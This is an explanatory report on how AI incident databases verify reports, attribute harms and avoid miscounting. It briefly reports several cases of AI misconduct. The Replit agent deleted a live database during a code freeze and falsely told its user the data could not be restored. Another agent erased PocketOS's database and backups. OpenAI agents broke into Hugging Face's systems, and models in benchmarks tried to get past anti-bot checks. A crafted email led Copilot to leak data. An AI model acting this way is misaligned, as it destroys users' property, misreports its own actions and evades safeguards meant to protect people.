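# Quality control for crowdsourced reporting of AI system failures

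## How AI failures come to be reported, and three ways the record goes wrong

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly helped cause harm or nearly did. The people who run these databases mostly have no access to the systems involved, so they work from news articles, court filings, volunteers' submissions and social media posts. Quality control means deciding whether this material is true, which AI system it concerns, whether it duplicates an existing entry, and what conclusions the totals support.

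### From an event to a database entry

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs software from plain-English instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, but the agent deleted SaaStr's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

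Lemkin posted the story on X as it unfolded. The agent's messages to him included a false statement that he could not restore the data. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that "the rollback did work", in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, called it "unacceptable" and listed new safeguards, including an automatic separation between development and live databases.

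The deletion was an *incident*, a specific event in which an AI system allegedly helped to cause harm or near harm. A *report* is one source document about an event, such as an article, a court filing or a post. A *record* is a database's entry for the event, to which its editors attach one or more reports. One such record is *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors build from public submissions. They attached five reports to this record, all news articles, including The Register's. The record includes a date (18 July 2025), a description that repeatedly uses the word "reportedly", and the name of its editor, Daniel Atherton, who is one of the database's *reviewers*, the paid or volunteer workers who judge reports and records. It also lists Replit as both *developer*, the party that built the AI system, and *deployer*, the party that put it to use.

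The five articles rely heavily on Lemkin's own posts, so they provide less confirmation than five independent reports would. When The Register published its article, Replit had not addressed those posts on any of its social media accounts. Masad's post is stronger evidence because he had good reason to deny the deletion if he could.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also has a record of the same event in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), but the two databases differ on whether the data loss was permanent. Software writes AIM's records from news articles. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes "permanent data loss" in its reason for classing the event as an incident, although Lemkin had announced on 19 July that the rollback worked.

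The deletion is also entry AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a case from June 2025, in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. They class the Replit case as realized and the Copilot case as demonstrated, because nobody documented a harmed Copilot customer. The Copilot finding fits the usual definition of a *hazard*, a danger that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so (the AIID calls this an "issue"). AIM applies the category very broadly, and in November 2026 its hazards included a news story about Chinese AI projects that depend on Nvidia chips under US export controls.

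An AI system's developer and deployer are often different parties, so a reviewer has to choose which to name when it fails. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a coding tool, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and every backup. The outage lasted 30 hours. A reviewer could attribute the failure to the model, to Cursor, or to PocketOS for giving the agent access to its backups, and each choice would count the failure against a different company.

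### Who collects the reports

The AIID is the oldest of the catalogues discussed here. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the work to late 2018. The database's founder, Sean McGregor, had noticed that the aviation and nuclear power industries systematically collected records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, helped at the start, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now maintains the database. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) recalled a "humble spreadsheet" and some trouble naming its contents. "Incidents" was chosen because "accidents" and "failures" left out intended harms, "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific.

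The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that, to fill the spreadsheet, research assistant Sam Yoon drew keywords from links that two earlier collectors had gathered, searched Google, and read the promising results on the first three pages. Google's ranking therefore helped shape the founding collection. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traces the database's identifiers to two older systems: the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each known software security flaw its own number, and the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident database.

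Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors then decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions in spring 2026. Of these, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors told the researchers that they submit passively, sending in an article about an incident after they read it.

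Anyone can submit reports, and named contributors average 40 submissions each, but much of the total comes from one person. eDiscovery Today (2026) looked at the site's leaderboard in June and found Atherton, the lead editor, at the top with 825 submissions, more than half the number of incidents. "Anonymous" came second with 157. (The leaderboard must be based on a narrower count than the one Mengesha and colleagues used, perhaps one credit per incident.)

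The database has grown since. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) listed 148 new incident numbers for May to July, ending at 1618. The AI Incident Database's home page showed number 1697 in September, and its *Large language model developers* page had reached at least 1836 by late November. Editors appear to open roughly 50 records a month, though this estimate is based on identifiers and not a count of records.

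The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) grows much faster than the AIID because nobody has to submit anything. It takes clusters of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. In mid-November 2026 it listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, some 4,500 more than in the spring. That is around 750 a month, about fifteen times the AIID's pace, though the two draw on largely the same news coverage. Hazards explain part of the gap, and duplicates, discussed at the end of this section, explain some of the rest.

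Three other collections are narrower or work differently. AIAAIC is a human-curated collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation. Kumar and colleagues built AIR by searching 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory (the Observatory), which searches posts on X for AI misbehaviour. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that software developers using AI at work had posted most of the Observatory's cases for the year. A failure enters the Observatory's collection only if a user notices it, thinks it worth mentioning and posts about it.

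| Database | Entries | Date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Spring 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Spring 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIM | About 19,051 incidents and hazards | Mid-November 2026 | OECD |
| AIR | 487 records | September 2026 | Kumar and colleagues |
| The Observatory | More than 1,600 cases from 2026 alone | 2026 | Eastern Eye |

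A single AIR record may describe a whole attack campaign or a software flaw that harmed nobody, so the records do not all count the same kind of thing. Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realized harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects the mix of sources they searched, not the risk of deploying an agent.

### What aviation learned about voluntary reports

US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report safety problems voluntarily and in confidence. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA merges several reports of one event into a single incident and warns users that the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs in total or give a stable trend.

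A hundred reports could come from 200 events of which people reported half, or from 10,000 events of which they reported one in a hundred, and readers can't determine which from the reports alone. If the number of reports doubles the next year, flying may have become more dangerous, or more crew members may have heard of the reporting form.

Such reports do supply detail about how things go wrong, which engineers need to prevent the next case. McGregor credits the reports' success in aviation to a blameless culture, in which people report failures because they know the system exists to prevent a recurrence.

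NASA's warning applies more strongly to AI incident databases. People who report aviation incidents usually took part in them or saw them, but the typical AIID contributor read about an incident in the news. A journalist first had to find the story, and an editor had to think it worth publishing.

### What the law requires, and why companies keep quiet about the rest

Compulsory reporting would avoid some of this, but the existing laws, which Mengesha and colleagues reviewed as of May 2026, cover few events. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of "systemic-risk" general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that common sense would include. California's SB 53 binds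 only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and covers only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 2027. Neither state requires public disclosure. The Replit deletion would very likely have fallen outside all three laws.

Reporting rules can miss larger events too. In summer 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials judged that the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn. The AIID's public record of the break-in, Incident 1604, had 12 reports by late November.

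In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) add two objections to New York's law. The law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, which is a poor guide to the risk from agents, and it gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

Companies know the most about their own failures, but McGregor says concern about liability keeps them silent. A plaintiff in a tort case has to establish harm, and if a company catalogues the harms its products cause, the plaintiff's lawyers may later obtain those records through legal discovery. This risk is growing, with a jury finding Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026 and roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. Many companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of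 the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Governments hesitate for a related reason. Collecting data that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits starts a political fight. But officials have long coordinated data on security flaws, and companies accept that this helps everyone, so McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents.

This explanation comes from an insider and nobody has measured the effect, though the incentive is plain enough. AI firms are also not always silent. GovAI lists their own disclosures among the ways the public learned of the 2026 break-ins.

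### Misattribution, duplicates and selection bias

People use the totals. For example, McGregor notes that The Guardian relied on the AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". A total can go wrong in at least three ways.

*Misattribution* means wrongly recording that AI was involved, or naming the wrong system, developer or deployer. On 13 November 2026 the OECD's monitor, AIM, listed as an AI incident an outage of more than 12 hours affecting Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot. Microsoft denied that AI had caused it. AIM's machine-written explanation mentions the denial but keeps the label because Copilot was among the services that failed. A company's denial proves little, but by that reasoning any server fault that takes down an AI assistant would count as an AI failure. If AI played no part, the total count is one too high. Naming the wrong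 company doesn't change the total, but it adds an incident to that company's count and leaves one out of the count for the company actually involved.

A *duplicate* is a second record for an event that already has one. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates inflate counts most for events that journalists cover repeatedly.

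Lumping has the opposite effect. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, but OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the news story about them as a single AIM entry.

*Selection bias* distorts a database when some kinds of failure are more likely than others to enter it. At least 15 of the AIID's 148 new incidents from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a deliberate search back through the local press. The search found incidents that the international press had ignored, but it also made Kosovo look far worse than neighbours whose newspapers nobody had searched. All of those records could be accurate. A reviewer who checks records one at a time can catch a misattribution or a duplicate, but not selection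 bias, because it results from missing records.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies because they depend on media coverage. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's systems may fail more often, they may have more *exposure*, or reporters may watch OpenAI more closely. Exposure means the amount of use, or the number of people or decisions, in which a given harm could have occurred. The incident count alone cannot separate these explanations.

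The errors can also mask one another. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in a year and 100 of them reach a database, whose editors also enter 20 duplicates by mistake and admit 10 events in which AI played no part. The database then shows 130 incidents. Removing the 30 mistaken entries makes the list more accurate but moves the count further from 1,000. Mengesha and colleagues judge that AI harms go unreported so often that even a database which overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That holds only while the missing events outnumber the false and repeated entries, which may not be the case for a widely covered harm with few real cases.

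## Establishing what happened and which AI system was involved

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) decide whether each submission describes an AI incident and, if it does, whose system to name. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules they follow, starting from the principle that the database records publicly documented allegations of harm and its editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true. By that standard, a good record matches its sources. The sources may still be wrong, and often nobody outside the companies concerned can find out.

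### Five questions for each submission

A submission normally becomes an incident only if the editor can answer yes to five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? The editor has to identify an occurrence or a traceable series of them. A general risk or trend does not qualify.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model may be unknown, but the editor needs a source that establishes that AI was at work.
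3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm? It is not enough that an AI company appears in the story, or that somebody planned to train AI on the data at stake.
4. Is there harm or credible near harm? Somebody or something has to suffer a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience, or come close to it.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential facts, and the editor has to be able to express any remaining doubt without writing speculation.

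Near harm has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A case counts if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. This definition is reasonable for a catalogue of harm, but it excludes cases in which a safeguard barely worked, which engineers would also want to study.

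The threshold for actual harm is fairly low. A court filing that the lawyer later corrects can qualify, as can an unjustified account suspension. But the error has to have consequences. If a chatbot invents a legal citation and the lawyer catches it in a private draft, this counts as a product error under the guide. It becomes an incident if the lawyer files a brief containing the citation.

AIM, the OECD's monitor, includes stories that the AIID would normally keep out of its incident collection. One AIM entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Fabricated Citations Undermine Biomedical Research Integrity* (2026), describes an audit led by Columbia University that found over 4,000 fabricated citations in biomedical papers. An AIID editor would normally class such a study as an issue rather than an incident, because it reports a pattern and not an event. Another entry, OECD's *AI Search Engines Fabricate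 News Citations, Undermining Publishers* (2025), covers a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found wrong or broken links in over 60% of the responses from eight AI search tools. The AIID normally excludes failures that occur only in testing.

The AIID's written criteria for incidents have also changed. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote that the database chose to index harms spread across society, even when nobody could observe them in any one person. The 2026 guide normally excludes aggregate claims that editors cannot break down into identifiable events. If editors apply the newer rule strictly, some stories that would have counted as incidents in 2024 now count as issues, so comparing the two years mixes two standards.

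### The but-for question

To judge whether AI helped to cause the harm, the editor asks whether the harm would probably still have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system's actions, outputs, omissions or permissions. If so, the editor excludes the event. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employee data through badly configured access controls. Any programme with those controls would have leaked the data, so AI is the purpose of the project but not a cause of the leak.

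An event can count as an AI incident even if the AI system worked as designed and was not the sole or main cause. One example is a fraud in which the swindler uses an AI tool to generate a convincing fake video.

Lawyers have long used but-for tests and know where they fail. In the textbook case, two fires reach a house together, each large enough to destroy it. Neither fire passes the test, because the other would have burned the house anyway. Many harms involving AI have a milder version of this problem, since a swindler without a voice-cloning tool might have hired an actor. The words "in substantially the same way" deal with most such cases, but they make the answer depend on how specifically the editor describes the harm. "A pensioner lost her savings to a telephone scam" could easily have happened without AI, but "a pensioner lost her savings after hearing her grandson's cloned voice"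 could not. Both sentences may describe the same phone call, and the guide has no rule for choosing between them.

Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose a program for reading X-rays misses a tumour that the radiologist would probably have missed as well. The program made no difference compared with having no program, but a working one would have detected the tumour. The guide accepts a failed detection as a way for AI to be implicated but does not specify which comparison the editor should make. A reviewer who compares with no program will reject cases that a reviewer who compares with a working program admits, and both can defend their decisions.

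The test is also permissive, because most events have many but-for causes. In the PocketOS case, the coding agent would not have deleted the backups if PocketOS had not given it access to them, or if Cursor had required human approval first. Meeting the test puts the AI system in the record but does not apportion blame, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to read it that way.

### Ranking the sources

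Each new record starts from a baseline report, the source the editor first uses to establish what happened. The guide's first choice is a public primary document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, a recall report or a company's own disclosure. Its second choice is independent reporting with clear sourcing, and its third is a specialised or local outlet with facts that nobody else has. A firsthand social media post is the last choice, for cases where it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it.

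This ranks sources by document type, which is not quite the same as ranking them by strength of evidence. In the Replit case, the news articles outrank Jason Lemkin's posts on X, although the articles drew heavily on those posts. A court filing is in the top category even when it contains only one party's accusations.

Atherton and McGregor partly correct for this. They ask editors to judge each source's independence, its closeness to the event, and whether it establishes that AI was involved, for example through an explicit admission or a technical description. They note that a company may give an authoritative account of what it did but protect itself when describing who was responsible, so the strongest records often combine primary documents with journalism.

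Editors match the wording of a title to the strength of the evidence. For a pending lawsuit, the editor writes "allegedly". If a company admits part of the event, the editor may state that part as fact and keep "allegedly" for whatever is still disputed. The editor also states a formal finding by a court or regulator as fact. After a settlement without an admission, the wrongdoing stays "alleged".

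Words like "reportedly" help readers only if editors use them selectively, because when everything is hedged, readers cannot tell which facts are in dispute. The AI Incident Database (AIID) repeatedly uses "reportedly" in its Replit record, although Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The AIID's *Incident 1193* concerns a $439,000 report with fabricated references that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. Its title calls the report "Purportedly Taxpayer-Funded", although there was little doubt about the funding.

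### Two borderline cases

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report about AI agents. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, later found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* describes a pattern that "reportedly suggested" someone had used an AI research tool without verifying its output, but adds that the system and the extent of AI involvement "remain unconfirmed".

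The other case is the Microsoft outage that AIM listed as an AI incident in November 2026.

| Question | KPMG's report | Microsoft's outage |
|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | Yes. KPMG published the report in October 2025. | Yes. The services failed in November 2026. |
| Identifiable AI system? | Doubtful. GPTZero inferred an AI tool from the pattern of errors. | Yes, Copilot. |
| Causal role? | Probably, if KPMG used such a tool. | No evidence of one. Copilot was among the services that failed, and Microsoft denies that AI was the cause. |
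| Harm or near harm? | Yes, though modest: false information under a well-known firm's name. | Only if somebody documents a serious consequence. |
| Adequate evidence? | Good for the faulty citations, weak for the use of AI. | Good for the outage, absent for an AI cause. |

The outage does not meet the causation criterion and probably does not meet the harm criterion. Under the guide's explicit rule on outages, thousands of complaints show that a failure was widespread, but they do not make lost service an AI incident. If the outage had delayed emergency care, the harm would have been serious enough, but an editor would still have had no evidence that AI caused it.

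The case of KPMG's report is harder to decide. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that a source reports AI generation as a fact, not a suspicion. On a strict reading, Incident 1563 fails that check. However, the record's number suggests that editors opened it between May and July 2026, before this version of the guide came out, and the guide's rules are only defaults. There is also a fair argument for keeping the record, because 40 faulty citations out of 45 are hard to attribute to ordinary carelessness and the description states what remains unconfirmed.

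Counts of AI incidents, however, leave out this doubt, since Incident 1563 adds one to the total just as a case with a full confession does. AIM's version leaves it out too. The machine-written summary in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) states as fact that AI generated the citations. Both databases rely on GPTZero's investigation, but only the AIID's readers learn that AI involvement is an inference.

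### How AIM's software sorts the news

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor (AIM) gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". AIM receives the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

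The software then labels the individual articles in the same way, using their content instead of the summary. If the articles' labels disagree with the event's, the event takes the most common label among the articles. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. If no article is labeled an incident or a hazard, the software labels the event unrelated. A third model, o3-mini, then uses three articles from different, highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm.

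These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations behind OpenAI's current ones. The OECD's description does not mention a later replacement. Newer models would probably misread fewer articles, but some of AIM's weaknesses come from its design, and newer models would not fix those.

Software that settles facts by a vote among news articles can count one source several times. If three outlets rewrite the same agency story, one journalist's judgment gets three votes, and a reporter who investigated independently is outvoted three to one. The software also inherits any overstatement in the press coverage. When Nebraska's Supreme Court criticised a lawyer's brief in March 2026, the judges called it "potentially AI-generated". Nebraska Public Media's headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), dropped the "potentially".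 The article quotes the court's words further down, but a summary built from headlines and opening lines may omit them.

The software writes an event's summary when the event first enters the monitor, and AIM adds articles to the event for four days. A company may take longer than that to investigate and deny that its AI was responsible.

The volume of news also makes filtering difficult. Irrelevant stories far outnumber real incidents and hazards, so a filter that wrongly admits only a small share of them can still produce a poor database. The OECD reports that AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. (Its page gives the number that get through as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. AIM's growth during 2026, around 750 entries a month, is closer to 30.) Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards and the software catches them all. If it wrongly admits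 1% of the other 980, it adds about 10 false entries, and a third of the day's list is wrong.

AIM's definition of an incident is also looser than the AIID's, covering any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles, and its description of the process mentions no human review of labels. AIID editors may also use AI tools, but the guide requires them to open the source and check every important field against it.

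### When AI may have played no part

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and concluded that uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system is unavoidable in this kind of reporting. A database therefore needs a rule for handling cases whose cause nobody has established.

A recent court case shows one way to get this wrong. In *State v. Smith*, which Nebraska's Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a defendant's appeal brief cited two cases that turned out to be invented. The lawyer admitted this and said she had not checked the citations properly. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but stated that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, but did not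 determine where the citations came from. This account comes from Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), part of a series on unexpected AI behaviour by the news site newswire.nz.

Axis Intelligence, a private firm, nevertheless included the case among the 48 incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the AI system. Including the case broke the tracker's published rules, which exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

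Axis screens documents with a text-matching rule and a language model that must quote the source exactly. Human editors can add entries too. The Agent Incident Registry also requires a verbatim supporting quotation for its records. This stops a model from inventing evidence, but Newsroom America points out that a genuine quotation may not support the label attached to it. The lawyer's denial contains the words "generative artificial intelligence", so a simple search for that phrase would have found a match. Newswire.nz could not establish whether the software, the model or a person was responsible for the entry.

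A stricter check would require a quotation from a named source asserting that AI produced the material. *State v. Smith* would fail because the only statement about AI that Newsroom America quotes from the case is a denial.

None of this shows that the lawyer was right. Chatbots are notorious for inventing cases, and lawyers facing discipline have reasons to deny using one. The same court had dealt with a similar denial nine months earlier. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, one side's brief was full of nonexistent or inaccurate citations, and the other side claimed that AI had written it. A case summary with the same title records that the lawyer denied using AI and blamed sloppy copying from Westlaw, a legal research service, and a cracked laptop screen. The court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal on 20 March 2026. The lawyer later reversed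 course and acknowledged a "grave error of judgment", according to Divorce.law, which relies on local news reports and is a weaker source than the court.

A reviewer working in March should therefore have recorded that the opposing party alleged AI use and the lawyer denied it. After the reversal, the reviewer could have recorded an admission. In December, *State v. Smith* was still at an earlier stage, with a denial and no finding. The evidence did not support Axis's entry when the firm published it, though the entry may well turn out to be true.

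A court did settle the matter in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, which is listed on the AI Incident Database's *ai research tools* page. A US federal appeals court found that ChatGPT had generated the false citations in a lawyer's brief and ordered her to pay the airline $1,000. The database's title for the incident includes the phrase "Court-Identified ChatGPT Citation Errors", so the reader knows the finding is the court's. The same page lists the KPMG case, but its description leaves the AI system unconfirmed.

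Fake videos raise the same problem, since a politician can dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated and a detection tool can wrongly flag it. Atherton and McGregor caution that a detector's output may not be enough to state as fact that a video is AI-generated. They suggest wording that presents this as a claim, such as "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". If later reporting leaves no support for AI's involvement, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

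These solutions put the doubt into prose, where anyone who downloads the data and counts rows will miss it. A separate field would serve them better. It could hold one of a few values, such as "admitted", "found by a court or regulator", "inferred by a third party", "alleged by an opponent" and "disputed". Paeth and colleagues describe a partial precedent, a classification scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures, in which annotators separate what is known about a failure's technical cause from what is only likely. In 2024 it covered 188 of the AIID's incidents. A similar field for AI involvement would let a researcher compare totals with and without the KPMG case.

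### When the record names the wrong product or company

An editor may know that AI was involved but not who developed it. The AIID guide forbids editors from naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other developer on the basis of a law firm's client list, the visual style of an image, or a product's popularity. If the source gives no name, editors use a general class such as "generative AI developers" or leave the name out.

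Guessing from popularity is banned because, although the most popular product is often the right answer, the wrong guesses would all inflate that product's count. Suppose that 100 records involve an unknown chatbot, and that 60 of these cases really involved the market leader. An editor who always names the leader is right 60 times, but the leader's count is then 40 too high and its competitors' combined count is 40 too low. Any comparison of the companies based on the database would mostly reflect the editor's assumption.

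Even when editors leave the name out instead of guessing, the named cases lean towards well-known companies. Users are probably more likely to name a famous product than an obscure one, and some people call any chatbot "ChatGPT". This bias is smaller than the one guessing introduces and easier to see, because the unnamed cases stay visible as a group.

The guide also separates companies from products. ChatGPT belongs in the field for implicated systems, and OpenAI in the field for developers. This helps with cases like PocketOS, where the model and the coding tool came from different companies. The developer field can hold several names, so the editor does not have to pick one. But the incident then counts once for each company, so the company totals add up to more than the number of incidents. Product names also hide changes, because a chatbot may keep its name for years while the company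 replaces the underlying model.

Investigators sometimes find the behaviour first and then have to work out which company was responsible. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI agents behave, published five pieces in its *Incident Investigations* in September and October 2026 about traces that agents had left on the public internet. Some of the traces were on urlquery, a public service for scanning web addresses. In one case, agents had used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult AI benchmark. One agent had split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown, both in this case and in another where a possible agent searched historical newspapers in five archives.

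A third piece does identify the models as MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. During benchmark runs, they tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to keep bots out. Transluce did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded. A reviewer still needs separate evidence of who ran the models, because the companies that built them may have had nothing to do with the tests.

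We know who published the KPMG report, but the use of AI is an inference. In Transluce's cases, such as the Garner recording, the behaviour points to an AI agent, but nobody knows whose it was. The AIID's test is lenient when the model is unknown and strict when AI involvement is uncertain. This seems right, because the model's name can be added if evidence emerges later, whereas an event that didn't involve AI should never be counted. The newspaper searches would probably still fail the test, because looking up old newspapers causes no obvious harm.

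### When the system gets the blame for what its user did

A defence lawyer in New Mexico appealed against a client's murder conviction with a brief that contained invented witnesses and police testimony. The state supreme court found that ChatGPT had fabricated them, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the court fined the lawyer. Judges elsewhere have also disciplined lawyers who submitted AI-generated documents without vetting them.

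Under the but-for test, both ChatGPT and the lawyer caused the false testimony to reach the court. If ChatGPT had not made it up, there would have been no false testimony to file, and if the lawyer had checked it, the court would never have seen it. A headline such as "ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal" is accurate but leaves out the lawyer, who had a professional duty to check.

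The AIID keeps the roles apart by using separate fields for the "alleged developer", "alleged deployer" and "alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties". In a case like this one, OpenAI would be the alleged developer and the lawyer the alleged deployer. "Alleged" here means that the fields record who reportedly played each role, not who was at fault. Atherton and McGregor add that an incident title summarizes what sources support and is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

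People who look only at a company's incident count miss this distinction. The Replit agent acted against its user's instructions. ChatGPT produced false text that a lawyer then chose to file. In a deepfake fraud, the software may do exactly what its maker intended. Each case adds one to the developer's total. The guide warns that a high count may reflect a broad range of products or editors' tagging habits, and does not automatically measure culpability.

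A short summary of the Deloitte case in Australia can draw attention to the model and away from the company that used it. OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) attributes the errors to hallucinations from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The false references may have come from the model, but Deloitte sold the report to the government and gave back part of the fee. A reviewer who wants to prevent similar cases needs to know about the missing check on the report at least as much as about the model.

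People also have motives to slant accounts of their own AI use. A lawyer may deny using AI to avoid a charge of misleading the court, or blame the chatbot because carelessness sounds better than dishonesty. A company may prefer to blame an employee. An admission against the speaker's interest, such as Replit's confirmation, deserves more weight than a denial.

### Measuring how often the attribution is wrong

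One doubtful entry in a tracker of 48 is about 2%, but that is not an error rate, because we do not know how many of the other 47 anyone checked. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) takes a more systematic approach to a related question, how well language models classify incidents. The tracker relies on these models, and its staff compared their ratings with a consensus of human experts in a pilot study. They note that the models occasionally invent details and tend to bunch their scores in a narrow part of a scale. The comparison is useful, but it does not establish that AI was involved in an incident, since a model and an expert can agree on the type of harm in a case that involved no AI.

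An audit could measure misattribution directly. The auditors would draw records at random and hide the names in the developer, deployer and system fields. Two people would then read the attached reports, search for later developments, and decide independently whether AI was involved and whose it was. Finally, they would compare their answers with the database's.

Suppose they check 200 records and find 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 12/200, or 6%. A different random 200 would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditors should also report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions. With p for the observed share, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

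(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 6% of 200 checked records are wrong (p = 0.06, n = 200), the interval is 0.068 ± 0.034, or about 3.5% to 10%. In a database of 1,800 records, roughly the AIID's size in late 2026, that would be about 60 to 180 wrong records. Checking 800 records and finding the same 6% would halve the uncertainty, narrowing the range to about 4.6% to 7.9%.

The auditors should report each kind of error separately, because they have different effects. If five of the 12 records involved no AI and seven named the wrong company, only the five inflate the total number of incidents, while the seven distort comparisons between companies. Descriptions that blame a system for its user's conduct are harder to score, because the facts may all be correct and only the emphasis wrong, so it would be sensible to count them separately.

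An error rate for the whole database also reveals little about the records on any one company. If a company appears in 10 of the 200 sampled records and one of those is wrong, the estimated error rate for its records is 10%, with an interval from about 2% to 40%. Checking whether the database is fair to that company requires a larger sample of its records.

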